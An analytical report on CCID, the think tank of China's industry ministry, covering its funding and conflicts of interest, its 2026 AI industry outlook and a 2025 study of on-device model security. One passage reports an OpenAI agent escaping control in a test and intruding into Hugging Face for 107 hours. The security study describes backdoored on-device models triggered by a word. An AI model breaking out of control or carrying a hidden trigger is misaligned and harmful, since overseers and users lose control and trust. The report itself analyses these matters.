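# CCID Think Tank and its research on AI industry and security in China

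## What CCID is and how it is tied to the industry ministry

The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) is a state research institution in Beijing that studies Chinese industry, electronics, software and artificial intelligence. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which makes industrial policy for manufacturing, electronics, software and telecoms. Its full Chinese name is 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, but Chinese writers usually shorten this to 赛迪研究院, the CCID Research Institute. Its policy research institutes are collectively called CCID Think Tank (赛迪智库), which is separate from its testing centre, media and companies.

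CCID Think Tank publishes studies of AI security and a yearly outlook for the AI industry. CCID engineers test AI chips and models, and its researchers help the industry ministry draft policy documents. CCID also sells advice to local governments and companies with a stake in Chinese AI policy. Its relationship to the ministry and who pays it therefore matter when judging its forecasts and recommendations.

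### A public institution directly under a ministry

CCID is legally a 直属事业单位, a public institution directly under a ministry. The Chinese state sets up public institutions (事业单位), including state hospitals and universities, to provide services. They can do research, run laboratories and charge fees, but unlike ministry departments, they do not govern. Officials in MIIT's electronics department, for instance, can manage programmes and prepare rules that the ministry then issues in its own name. CCID can help write such rules but cannot issue them.

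The younger China Academy of Industrial Internet has the same legal form, and its duties suggest what that form involves. According to the academy's budget document, 中国工业互联网研究院's *2026年度部门预算* (2026), China's central staffing office approved the academy's creation in 2018. The academy ranks as a full bureau under MIIT, and its tasks include studying strategic questions and proposing policy.

CCID works under the ministry's Communist Party group, the committee of senior officials that runs MIIT. CCID's president, Zhang Li, repeated this in January 2024 when he presented the year's plans, according to the in-house magazine of 赛迪研究院 (2024). Officials from 19 of the ministry's offices and departments attended that meeting, as did Su Bo, a former vice minister who chairs CCID's academic committee. CCID is therefore less free than an independent think tank to choose its own leaders and research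 questions. Its researchers may disagree with officials in private, but they are unlikely to say publicly that a policy has failed, so CCID's approval of an MIIT policy is not an independent second opinion.

Some individual CCID staff also have ties to the ministry. The magazine's editors profiled young employees who had won awards. One, a deputy head of CCID's general office, had earlier been seconded to the minister's office. Another, a deputy head of the institute for new industrialization, had helped draft several policy documents. ("New industrialization" is the Chinese leadership's term for upgrading industry through innovation, digital technology and cleaner production.) The profiles are good evidence that CCID staff take part in drafting, but they reveal little about what difference the staff made, because CCID published them to praise its own people and they don't specify which passages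 anyone wrote.

CCID researchers also do fieldwork with officials. In late May 2026 they travelled to Qinghai province with MIIT's electronics department, and the group visited eight companies and talked with eleven, according to China Electronics News' *1—4月规上电子信息制造业增加值同比增长14%* (2026).

CCID's institute for new industrialization is also MIIT's Research Center for New Industrialization. The same team can therefore appear as part of a think tank on one occasion and as an arm of the ministry on another. When CCID and the ministry's centre jointly organise an event, the two names do not refer to separate organisations.

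### Institutes, testing centre and companies

赛迪研究院's *2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告* (2025), a notice recruiting postdoctoral researchers, gives the most recent full set of figures. CCID dates from 2000 and has 19 think tank institutes, the China Software Testing Center and 20 controlled companies, including CCID Consulting. More than 2,600 people work there, over 53 per cent of whom have a master's degree or a doctorate. It has branches in Tianjin, Sichuan, Chongqing, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Shandong and Hainan. b2match's *Jian Gong*, an English profile of CCID on a site for arranging business meetings, gives what look like older figures of 18 institutes and more than 2,000 staff.

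The notice lists six lines of business for CCID: research, testing and certification, media and exhibitions, technology services, the transfer of advanced technology, and industrial investment and finance. CCID also does the daily work of a national advisory committee on manufacturing.

Several institutes work on AI. The informatization and software institute covers AI as software and cloud computing. "Informatization" is the usual translation of 信息化, the spread of information technology through the economy. The electronic information institute studies AI in phones and other devices, and the integrated circuits institute studies chips. An institute for policy and regulation wrote a 2025 study of the safety of large models that run on a user's own device, and a group on the intelligent economy also publishes on AI.

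It is less clear whether the cybersecurity researchers form a separate institute. In the notice, 赛迪研究院 treats cybersecurity as a research field that covers AI security, alongside data security and computing networks. The field called "artificial intelligence" has two posts, one for a researcher on industry trends and one covering regulation and technical evaluation, including the governance of algorithms, ethical norms and autonomous systems.

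### Who pays, and the conflict of interest

By its own count, CCID has served more than 20 national ministries, 400 local governments and 5,000 companies. Ministries want research and drafts, local governments buy plans for their industries, and companies buy market studies, tests and certificates.

A public institution can get most of its income from such fees. The Chongqing Industry and Informatization Development Center (重庆市工业和信息化发展中心), a city-level body, expects 6.0 million of its 48.5 million yuan in 2026 to come from the public budget and the rest from business, according to its *2026年单位预算情况说明* (2026). CCID is far larger and its mix of income may be quite different, but its commercial side is not small. One manager at the testing centre built a sales team of 40 people with a target of 460 million yuan, according to his profile in the 赛迪研究院 magazine.

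CCID Consulting, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, sells research and planning to governments, industrial parks and companies, according to its profile on the brokerage site moomoo. An undated RTTNews item, *CCID Consulting Co Ltd Profit Drops In Full Year*, reports full-year revenue of 287.1 million yuan, down from 301.9 million the year before, and profit of 74.4 million. In the first half of 2026, turnover fell to 78.7 million yuan from 129.3 million a year earlier, and profit fell to 5.5 million from 43.0 million, according to CCID Consulting's *Interim Report 2026* (2026).

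This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. A city that has paid for an AI industry plan wants the industry to grow and national policy to support it, while CCID staff forecast the growth, advise on the policy and sell the plan. The testing centre's clients include ministries and state companies such as China Mobile and State Grid, but also Tencent, Baidu and JD, according to an undated brochure, 中国赛迪实验室's *软件测评实验室*. The centre evaluates AI chips and models, and its staff help write software testing standards. Sometimes one person holds both a policy job and a testing job. In 2024 a deputy head of CCID's industrial policy institute was also general manager of a unit that tests robots and intelligent equipment.

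Companies can also influence CCID without paying. In March 2024 CCID invited An Xiaopeng, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, which sells public cloud services, to lecture its researchers on AI in industry. He argued that public clouds, in which many customers rent capacity on shared computers, use their machines five to ten times as efficiently as private clouds, which he called a backward form of production. In the discussion, a researcher from the informatization and software institute also favored public cloud, calling it the most critical measure for innovation in industry.

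An may well have been right about efficiency. CCID would also be a worse adviser if its staff never met the people who build AI systems. In January 2024, Xin Guobin, then a vice minister, named closeness to companies as one of CCID's advantages. These cases show a motive and an opportunity for bias, but they do not show that CCID has ever changed a finding to suit a client.

### Outlets

CCID's purpose, according to its English-language b2match profile, is to support decision-making, provide services to industries and engage in "swaying public opinion". The last phrase is probably blunter than CCID intended. It looks like a translation of 舆论引导 ("guiding public opinion"), a standard task of Chinese state media and one of the areas in which Zhang Li reported progress in 2024. Still, it suggests that CCID publishes to persuade as well as to inform.

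CCID publishes only part of its work. Zhang planned to strengthen "information reporting" (信息报送) in 2024, a Chinese government term for short internal reports to leaders, and CCID gives its staff prizes for such reports.

CCID Think Tank's most regular public products are its yearly outlooks. Around the turn of each year, its research groups review an industry and forecast the next twelve months. For example, in December 2023 China Electronics News (2023) printed the outlook for electronics manufacturing, in which the group estimated growth in 2023 at about 3 per cent and expected a steadier 2024. The AI outlook is one of these yearly outlooks. CCID also has periodicals, which its managers describe as "five newspapers and eleven journals".

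CCID's work appears most often in China Electronics News (中国电子报), a newspaper with formal ties to CCID. Every Chinese newspaper has a supervising authority and one or more sponsors, which it prints on its masthead. The June 2026 front page that carried 路's *中国制造迎来“专精特新时刻* (2026) lists MIIT as the supervisor, and the newspaper's own publishing house and a CCID media investment company as the sponsors. The page is also labeled "CCID publication" (赛迪出版物). The paper's Party members make up most of one Party branch at CCID Media. Its reports on CCID are useful for dates, names and quotations, but its coverage and praise of CCID are not independent.

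CCID gathers officials, scholars and executives each year at the CCID Forum. According to 陈's *聚焦2026赛迪论坛* (2026), the forum on 2 April 2026 had a main session, four parallel sessions on industry and a closed meeting on theory, and CCID released 16 reports there. CCID also added Peking University, Tsinghua and others to a research network it had started with seven universities under MIIT.

Two former vice ministers of MIIT gave speeches, Su Bo on smart manufacturing and Wang Jiangping on the risks of AI. Wang separated faults in the technology, such as invented answers and biased data, from harms in use, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. He also described risks that may emerge as AI grows more capable, including that whoever leads the technology could define human values for everyone else. He wanted models to stay aligned with human values as those values change, and he called for international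 coordination on AI weapons and on AI that spreads biological or nuclear technology. Wang spoke as a guest, so CCID may not share his views, but his speech gives some idea of what a ministry think tank is willing to present on its main stage.

### Other institutes under the same ministry

MIIT has several research institutes, and journalists often identify them only as "a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology". In August 2026 one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), estimated that China's AI industry had grown 40 per cent in 2025 to more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 177 billion dollars). *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40%* (Zhang, 2026) names CAICT only in the second paragraph, so a reader who knew of CCID's forecasts might have credited the estimate to CCID.

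CAICT was formerly the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and its engineers played a large part in testing equipment for China's 5G networks, according to DigiChina's *China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* (2018), a profile from a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy. Its experts also contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and wrote white papers on AI safety and ethics. It now also covers smart manufacturing and the industrial internet, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology*. Its subjects therefore overlap heavily with CCID's, and a study's subject is a poor guide to which institute wrote it.

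The China Electronics Standardization Institute is easier to tell apart from CCID because its core business is technical standards. It dates from 1963, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *China Electronics Standardization Institute*. It provides the secretariats of 17 national standards committees and handles the Chinese side of 55 international ones, according to its employer profile on the job site Zhaopin. Like CCID, it is a public institution directly under MIIT that advises the government on policy and sells testing services to companies.

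### Safety, security and the word anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, which is protection against accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is protection against attackers. CCID's writers use it in both senses, often within a few pages. In the 2024 magazine, it appears in the name of the ministry's work safety department (安全生产司), which deals with industrial accidents, and in the term for cybersecurity (网络安全). The word also covers the secure supply of parts and materials.

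When the subject is AI, context does not always show whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing AI systems from doing serious unintended harm, up to and including humans losing control of them. The Chinese 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) can mean that, but it can also mean protecting a model from hackers or keeping personal data from leaking, and a single Chinese document may use the term for all of these. CCID's recruitment notice lists AI *anquan* under cybersecurity, beside data security, so "AI security" is the natural translation there. The same notice also puts *anquan* next to reliability and performance in a post for testing AI in mobile networks, where "safety" fits at least as well.

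## The 2026 outlook for China's AI industry

CCID (赛迪研究院) released its AI outlook for 2026 in late December 2025. Liu Lichao, a deputy head of AI research at CCID's informatization and software institute, gave the main figures to the state news agency Xinhua (2025), and China Electronics News printed the text on 13 January 2026. CCID's AI industry group makes five judgments in the outlook, on market size, technology, computing power and data, agents, and applications, then identifies four problems and gives four sets of recommendations.

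The group measured little itself and took most of its figures from ministries and market research companies. Its five judgments contain only three numerical forecasts for 2026: the size of the world AI market, AI's share of China's computing power, and the use of agents by large companies' data teams.

### The size of the industry

The group wrote that by September 2025 China's core AI industry had passed 900 billion yuan and the country had more than 5,300 AI firms, crediting both figures to MIIT. Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) attributes the same figures to CAICT, but only the number of firms there refers to September 2025. The 900 billion yuan is the total for 2024, when the industry grew 24 per cent. A week before CCID released its outlook, People's Daily (2025) reported on its front page that CAICT expected more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025.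 The group used the 2024 total to illustrate "explosive" growth in 2025, probably because it confused the two dates.

On 2 December 2026 Wei Wei, director of MIIT's science and technology department, put the core AI industry above 1.2 trillion yuan and the number of firms above 6,600, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The yuan figure shows no measurable growth in 2026, although it is a third higher than the 900 billion in the outlook. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported in March that the minister, Li Lecheng, had already given more than 1.2 trillion yuan and 6,200 firms for 2025. *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (Wang, Sun and Du, 2026) dates the December figure only as "currently". The industry has very likely grown, since "more than 1.2 trillion" can hide a large increase, but these figures don't show by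 how much.

The figures in the yearly outlooks aren't consistent with each other either. The same group's outlook for 2024, printed in China Electronics News (2024), put the core industry at 500 billion yuan in 2023. But if the industry passed 900 billion after growing 24 per cent in 2024, it must have been about 726 billion in 2023. The definition or the source changed between the outlooks, and the group did not mention it.

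The "core AI industry" is also a broader category than its name suggests. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives CAICT's breakdown for 2024: 309.9 billion yuan from infrastructure, 31.5 billion from models and model frameworks, and 566.5 billion from applications, where AI phones, computers and connected cars drove the growth. Models and frameworks account for about 3.5 per cent of the total, so strong phone sales can raise it even if the companies that train models earn very little.

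For future growth in China, the group quoted three market research companies. The last column below applies each yearly rate for five years.

| Company | Period | Growth a year | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRFR | 2025–2035 | 30.6% | 3.8 times the start |
| Statista | 2025–2031 | 41.8% | 5.7 times |
| Grand View Research | 2025–2030 | 47.1% | 6.9 times |

Over five years, a market of 100 billion yuan would grow to about 380 billion at 30.6% a year and about 690 billion at 47.1%. That difference would matter to a city deciding how many data centres to build. The group wrote that growth would stay fast, but it did not choose between the forecasts, explain the gap or offer its own figure.

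The 2024 outlook likewise put IDC's estimate of world investment in AI in 2023, 154 billion dollars, next to a Frost & Sullivan forecast of 615.8 billion dollars for the world AI market in 2024. The fourfold gap must come mainly from differences in what the two companies count, since no market research company expected the market to quadruple in a year.

### Technology, computing power and data

The group expected AI models in 2026 to learn more about physical space, which would help robots and self-driving cars, and to move from "shallow" statistical association to reasoning about causes. It set no thresholds or tests for these changes, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. Its evidence from 2025 consists mostly of Chinese successes, such as an audio and video model from Tsinghua University and others that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini on several evaluations. GPT-4o came out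 in May 2024, so it was a weak comparison by the end of 2025.

The group expected AI computing, the capacity suited to training and running AI models, to pass 35 per cent of all Chinese computing power in 2026. The government had set 35 per cent as its target for 2025 in a 2023 plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At the end of 2024, AI accounted for 90 of China's 280 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations per second), or about 32 per cent, according to MIIT figures in an article from the Fujian government (2025). The group was therefore forecasting a rise of about three percentage points in two years, which would reach the government's target a year late.

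MIIT's 2026 announcements give a figure for AI computing but not for total computing, so they cannot be used as a direct check. They also use a different scale. The ministry put AI computing at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), nearly nine times the 90 EFLOPS of six months before. New data centres cannot explain so large an increase in half a year. Zhou and Tang (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, label the June 2026 figure as FP16, meaning calculations on 16-bit numbers. Chips do these much faster than calculations on 32-bit numbers, which the older series probably counts.

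AI computing has grown very fast even within the newer series. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) puts it at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year. This allows a rough test of the forecast. In the older series, China had 190 EFLOPS of other computing at the end of 2024. Even if that doubled by the end of 2026, AI computing would need to reach only about 205 EFLOPS, 2.3 times its starting level, to make up 35 per cent of the total. In the newer series, it more than tripled in the fifteen months to September 2026. Growth on the older scale may be slower because recent chips are especially good at 16-bit work. Even so, the share has almost certainly passed 35 per cent, so the group's forecast was right but much too cautious.

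The group's figure for 2025 was also too low. The group quoted an estimate of 1,037.3 EFLOPS of AI computing power from IDC and the server maker Inspur, which IDC (2025) had published as a forecast ten months earlier, in February 2025. In January 2026 an MIIT vice minister put the actual figure at 1,590 EFLOPS, according to China Daily (2026). IDC has since raised its figures too. Its *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026) puts China at 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, up 87.9 per cent, which implies about 1,371 for 2025. In the February 2025 forecast, China would not reach 2,781.9 EFLOPS until 2028. IDC and MIIT may count differently, but both now give much higher figures than the group did.

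The group expected data quality and sharing to improve in 2026, but again gave no figure. It noted that seven national data-labelling centres had processed 17,282 terabytes and that China had more than 300 high-quality datasets for medicine, industry, education and other fields. By December 2026 the labelling network had expanded from the seven pilot cities to include 32 others, though this is little evidence that the data had improved.

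### Agents and applications

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a company's database. The group's examples for 2025 included Zhipu's AutoGLM, which operates shopping and social media apps on a phone, and a Baidu agent for finance. It also counted earphones and robots as "hard agents". It quoted an IDC forecast for 2026 that half of the data teams at China's 500 largest companies would use agents to prepare and analyse data.

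IDC's September 2026 report puts the penetration of agents in China at 81.0 per cent. This doesn't confirm the earlier forecast, because one figure covers data teams at large companies and the other covers deployment in general. IDC's forecasts also need checking. The same report forecasts that the world's use of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) will grow by 4,822.6 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030, which would multiply it almost six million times. IDC may have given the total growth as a yearly rate, since a total of about 49 times would fit its forecast of 28 times as many active agents.

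In its January text, the group complained that models lose track in work with many steps and are poor at breaking a task into parts. Agents then improved at long tasks faster in some fields than this would suggest. By September, according to IDC, companies were using coding agents at scale, because programming is already digital and its results are easy to check. Office agents had also spread quickly. In manufacturing, healthcare and energy, however, agents were still in trials and far from practical use, so the group's complaint still applied fairly well there.

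An accident in July 2026 also showed how long an agent can keep going. An OpenAI agent got out of control during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, the largest open-source AI community, in an intrusion that lasted 107 hours, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2027年AI值得关注的五大趋势* (2026).

In its last judgment, on applications, the group expected AI to move from customer service into research and production in 2026, and robots to come into large-scale use. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. It had more than 30,000 smart factories, which the group credited with raising production efficiency by 22.3 per cent. Companies working on embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot) raised 25.7 billion yuan in the first ten months of 2025.

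MIIT's later figures are a poor test of this. In December 2026 Wei said that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers used AI, but Li had given the same threshold for the end of 2025. Wei also counted over 400 models of humanoid robot, which does not show how many are in use. His figure of more than 100 million AI phones, computers and other devices shipped in the first half of 2026 is better evidence that AI products are reaching buyers.

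### Four problems

The first problem the group lists is foreign restrictions. Chinese companies have trouble getting advanced training chips and the cloud services that run on them, which raises costs and slows new products, and they face hidden barriers when they bid for projects abroad. Part of the shortage is worldwide, though. IDC expects suppliers to be able to meet 71 per cent of global demand for AI computing in 2027, down from 79 per cent in 2024, partly because chip and memory factories expand more slowly than demand.

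The second problem is weak performance on complex work. The group wrote that medical diagnosis and industrial inspection need accuracy above 99.9 per cent, which general models cannot deliver. Models also misapply legal exceptions and make up drug doses and legal provisions.

The third worry is a shortage of good data. The group cited an estimate by the research organization Epoch that AI developers would use up high-quality data in 2026, and it put the Chinese share of one widely used training dataset at only 1.3 per cent. Data owners also keep their data to themselves, and copyright lawsuits make data more expensive.

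The fourth problem is money. Training and running models costs a lot, companies are not used to paying for AI, and consumers resist fees. Many firms that build applications depend on one-off projects or government subsidies. The group added that AI in industry and medicine was mostly still in trials. This is hard to reconcile with its fifth judgment, that AI is spreading from pilots to the whole economy. IDC's findings nine months later suggest that the more pessimistic assessment was closer to the truth.

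### Recommendations and a "CUDA-like" software base

The group's first recommendation is to develop core technology, including new kinds of model, high-end chips and faster links between chips. It also wants China to build a "CUDA-like" software ecosystem. CUDA is the software programmers use to run general computing on Nvidia's chips, and AI developers have written code for it for well over a decade. To replace it, a rival chip needs compilers, operator libraries and frameworks, all of which the group lists. Compilers turn a program into instructions for a particular chip. Operator libraries hold ready-made, tuned versions of common calculations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Frameworks let a researcher describe a model without thinking about the chip.

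Without this software, a company that buys Chinese chips may have to rewrite its code and then find that it runs slowly, even if the hardware has good specifications. The advice therefore makes sense, but it is difficult to follow because developers prefer the platform that other developers already use. The group also did not discuss whether competing Chinese chip makers should share one platform or each build their own.

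The group recommends improving data through common standards, clearer ownership rules and protected settings in which organizations can use each other's data without handing it over. It wants the national AI investment fund to back companies near a technical breakthrough, and it calls for more public money for Chinese frameworks, operating systems and development tools. It suggests spreading applications through demonstration projects under the AI Plus policy, and through subscriptions or usage fees instead of one-off contracts. Each proposal addresses one of the four problems the group identified reasonably well. But the group did not rank the proposals or give their costs or deadlines, so an official with a limited budget would not know what to do first.

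### Safety in this and other outlooks

The outlook mentions AI safety once, in the passage on agents, where the group wrote that mechanisms for "security protection and ethical governance" would continue to be explored. It did not name a danger or propose a measure. Safety is not among the four problems or the four recommendations. The group treated invented drug doses as a performance fault that keeps hospitals from buying, although a wrong dose can also harm a patient.

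The same group wrote more than this two years earlier. Its 2024 outlook listed how to regulate AI without holding back its growth as one of four problems, and mentioned ethics, safety and harm to third parties. The group recommended standards for testing the safety and reliability of large models, limits on where different types of model may be used, and better tools for detecting AI-generated text. It also proposed that developers register training runs for models above a certain size, but the stated aim was to reduce the number of near-identical models rather than to improve safety.

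The evidence for 2025 is indirect and doesn't show what the AI industry group itself thought that year. An article on training data that China Electronics News printed in that year's outlook season called for encryption, access controls and regular security checks, which protect data more than they protect people from AI. In April 2025, CCID's electronic information institute named the ethics and safety of large models as one of three major challenges. Its slides (CCID, 2025) cover privacy, bias and who is responsible when AI causes harm. Together with the 2024 outlook, the slides make it unlikely that CCID has a rule against discussing safety in work on industry.

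CAICT writes more about safety. The preface to *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (CAICT, 2026) presents safety governance as one of the year's developments. *2026人工智能产业十大关键词报告* (CAICT, 2026), published in October, pairs advances in capability with the "frontier risks" they bring. An industry outlook can evidently cover safety as well. CCID's group may have left safety to colleagues who specialize in it, but an official who read only the group's outlook would not learn that agents carry serious risks.

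CCID had not published an outlook for 2027 by early December 2026, which fits its usual timing. It will be writing that outlook after the break-in at Hugging Face. In October, Science and Technology Daily listed safety first among the AI trends for 2027 that it took from the American magazine Forbes.

### The "intelligent economy" article of May 2026

In May 2026 a different group at 赛迪研究院 published an article on ten new fields of the "intelligent economy". Most of them cover the same subjects as the outlook, including chips, computing, data, devices and the use of AI in industry. The main additions are about how companies make money. The article describes a market in tokens, with Chinese use above 140 trillion a day in March 2026, and "agents as a service", which customers rent by subscription. It also lists open-source AI as a separate field, in which companies attract users with a free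 model and then charge for hosting or custom work.

They are more optimistic than their colleagues were in January, who had found no lasting business model. They wrote that large models had moved from technical trials to commercial use at scale. Growth in token use means people are using AI more, which partly supports this view, but a company can sell many tokens at a loss.

Safety is not one of the ten fields. The outlook recommends AI companions as a growing business because emotional ties keep customers coming back, and it welcomes the prospect of AI tutors that adjust their teaching to a student's facial expressions. It does not mention dependence or privacy in either case.

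## The 2025 report on the safety of AI models that run on devices

On 20 October 2025, CCID's policy and regulation institute, which is also a legal services centre for industry and information technology, devoted an issue of its journal to the safety of on-device large models, which developers compress to run on a phone, a home device or a factory computer. CCID's AI industry group wrote almost nothing about safety in its outlook two months later. CCID credits the study to Tang Qi, Yao Qinzhou, Li Yujia and Peng Jian, who directs the institute. Peng wrote in the foreword that the study should serve as a reference for policymakers, companies and users.

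### How a large model fits on a phone

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns in training and uses in its calculations. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes if each is a 32-bit number, which is more than the working memory of almost any phone.

The report lists four ways to shrink a model. Quantization stores each number less precisely, for example in 8 bits, which would bring the same model down to 7 gigabytes. Pruning removes connections or artificial neurons that contribute little. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Low-rank factorization replaces a big table of numbers with two thin ones whose product is nearly the same as the original. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, while two tables of 4,000 by 100 have 800,000 in total.

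A compressed model can't do everything the original could. Most products therefore split the work, according to 赛迪研究院. The small model on the phone handles frequent, simple requests, such as recognising a voice command. When a task is too hard for that model, the phone removes identifying details, encrypts the data and sends it to a larger model in the cloud.

This weakens the main argument for on-device models, which is privacy. The study says early on that sensitive data does not need to leave the device. A few pages later, it says that many phone functions still depend on the cloud, so the "on-device large model" does not live up to its name. The later passage more accurately describes the phones people buy.

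### The phone assistant

The phone assistant is one of the three settings in the study. Six months earlier, CCID's electronic information institute had written about AI phones as an industry to promote and thought they could become a new pillar of the smartphone business, according to 赛迪研究院. The policy institute looked at what such a phone has to do to be useful.

Suppose a user asks for a takeaway from the best-rated Sichuan restaurant nearby. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out what is on it and taps a button, and repeats this until it has placed the order. It uses the accessibility permission to tap buttons in other companies' apps. This permission exists so that software can help disabled people use a phone. A program that has it can read everything on the screen, follow what the user does and imitate touches.

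A malicious app with the same permission could read a bank password or a text-message code and then transfer money. The report also criticises phone makers. It says that on some phones, which it does not name, the permission switches on automatically when a command starts and off again afterwards, so the user can hardly notice or control it.

Some data flows are also hidden. The assistant often has to send the instruction or a screenshot to a server for interpretation, and a screenshot can contain chats and browsing history. Users rarely know whether the company trains its models on this material. The screenshot may also show messages from friends who have not agreed to share them, though the report does not mention this.

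Data also moves between apps. To book a flight to Shanghai, the assistant may check the date in a calendar, find the starting point in a map app and pay through a third app. If the user's details later leak, it is hard to establish whether the phone maker, an app developer or an outside service is responsible, and the user may not know whom to sue.

赛迪研究院 proposes that companies explain the accessibility permission in plain language and leave it off until the user agrees. The assistant should ask for each permission when a function needs it, and one settings page should let users see and withdraw them all. Before sharing data, the phone should show which app will receive it and why. 赛迪研究院 also wants laws or standards to give the phone maker the main responsibility for the platform, with separate duties for app developers and model providers.

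These measures would make hidden access visible, but they rely heavily on the user's attention. A task that runs through five apps could produce five requests for consent, and many people will tap "agree" just to finish the task. The report acknowledges that users miss important terms in long agreements, yet it still lists careful reading of privacy policies among users' duties. It also doesn't propose that apps give assistants an interface for limited requests, which would remove much of the need to read the screen.

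### Voice hubs and factory computers

A voice hub, such as a smart speaker, controls a home's lights, locks and cameras. Many devices come with weak default passwords, and an intruder who guesses one could open the front door. If the devices do not encrypt their messages well, an attacker could change "close the window" into "open the window". The hub also has to listen constantly for its wake word, and its owner cannot check the maker's claim that the hub records only after hearing that word.

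The only real incident in the report is a 2020 flaw in Xiaomi cameras that let users see images from other people's homes through a Google Nest Hub. It is a fair warning about connected homes, but it happened before large language models ran on such devices. The remedies are mostly good practice for any connected device: strong passwords, regular updates, encryption and a separate home network for smart devices.

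The report examines factory "edge nodes", computers that process data close to the machines because sending it to the cloud would take too long. A model on an edge node can detect from a motor's vibration and temperature that a bearing is wearing out. It can also inspect products and adjust the machines that made them. Many edge nodes stand unattended, so an attacker may get in through a USB port, steal production secrets or change a robot's commands so that it moves dangerously. The report recommends limited access rights, stronger logins, regular audits and locked cabinets.

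Little of this advice covers mistakes that a model makes without any attacker. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CCID's sister institute CAICT, describes control systems for mines in which the model has to output its confidence and the main reasons for its decision. The system then checks the decision against a fixed set of safety rules, which would catch some errors that a locked cabinet cannot prevent.

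### Nine risks in three classes

The 2025 report sorts the risks into three classes of three. Data risks are leaks, tampering and unauthorised use. Model risks are theft, tampering and misuse. Algorithm risks are bias, adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool the model) and decisions that nobody can explain. Most of these concern security against attackers more than safety from accidents, although the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

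The model risks are the most closely tied to devices. A cloud company keeps its model on its own servers, where outsiders can usually only send it questions, but a phone maker gives a copy to every customer. An attacker can extract the file from storage or memory, try to break its encryption and study it for as long as they like. An attacker with full control of the device can also replace the model with one that has a backdoor, which behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. 赛迪研究院 gives the example of a smart speaker altered to wake up whenever a sentence contains a certain word.

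A stolen model also makes adversarial attacks easier, because the attacker can calculate which small changes to an image will mislead the model. A few stickers on a traffic sign might make a car misread it.

The classes overlap somewhat, since adversarial attacks appear under both data tampering and algorithms. Some examples have little to do with devices, such as a recruitment model that gives women lower scores, which an employer could just as well run on a server.

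The nine risks do not include hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. This is a serious omission because an assistant that acts for its user could hallucinate and book the wrong flight, even if nobody has attacked the phone and the user has agreed to every permission. In CAICT's own tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10 per cent of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 per cent.

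### The proposed rules

About a third of the report is on governance. It recommends that companies obtain "separate consent" for the accessibility permission, so that users agree to it on its own and not as part of a package. It also recommends that companies assess privacy risks before they develop and release an on-device product, and cites the European Union's data protection law as a model. China's Personal Information Protection Law already requires both separate consent and a prior assessment for sensitive personal data, so the proposals are less new than they sound. They are still useful, mainly because they would apply these requirements more clearly to phone assistants.

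The report also proposes changes to fill gaps in the law. It recommends a clear distinction between data on the device and data in the cloud, and a system for registering and reviewing algorithms that have major effects on individuals or the public. It also recommends that lawmakers settle who has rights over "personal memory models", which gather a great deal of one person's data.

They then give each party its own duties:

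| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Device makers | Secure start-up, checks on system software, vetting of apps, control of sensitive permissions |
| Model providers | Sound training data, defence against attacks, monitoring after release, liability for faults in the model |
| App developers | Collecting only necessary data, explaining its use, checking outside models |
| Cloud providers | Encryption, access control, compliance with rules on storing data and sending it abroad |
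| Users | Reading privacy policies, granting permissions carefully, installing updates |

This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle the case of the Shanghai flight. The report does not explain who would have to prove where a leak happened, or how several companies would share the compensation. Without such rules, a user could still lose against four companies that all blame each other.

赛迪研究院 recommends that government departments cooperate on enforcement, perhaps under a special AI body or expert committee. Regulatory sandboxes would let companies test new products under controlled conditions while officials learn how the technology works and draft suitable rules. Officials would also use automated tools to look for violations in products already on sale. Penalties would include large fines, suspension of business, loss of licences and, in serious cases, criminal charges. 赛迪研究院 doesn't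 suggest amounts for the fines.

The report also calls for common safety standards for design, operation and testing, on the grounds that protection varies between manufacturers. It cites an existing guide from a telecoms industry association (电信终端产业协会) on the safety of on-device models in mobile devices, but does not explain what that guide lacks. The guide requires code signing and integrity checks, which show whether someone has altered the software.

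Like the AI outlook, the report does not rank its remedies or give a budget or timetable for them. Phone makers would be the obvious place to start, because they control the accessibility permission and could introduce several of them through a software update.

### Certification and CCID's own business

The report calls for independent bodies to certify on-device products. These bodies would inspect the code, try to break into the product, test the model for bias and review how the company handles data. Products that pass would carry a mark, and the results would be public. The report's last paragraph predicts that certifiers will play an increasingly important role in the industry.

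CCID has a testing business that could gain from this, an interest the 赛迪研究院 study does not mention. Stricter rules would probably also bring the policy institute more clients. Its April 2025 slides on AI ethics list the services it sells, including compliance plans for companies' AI products and advice for software parks.

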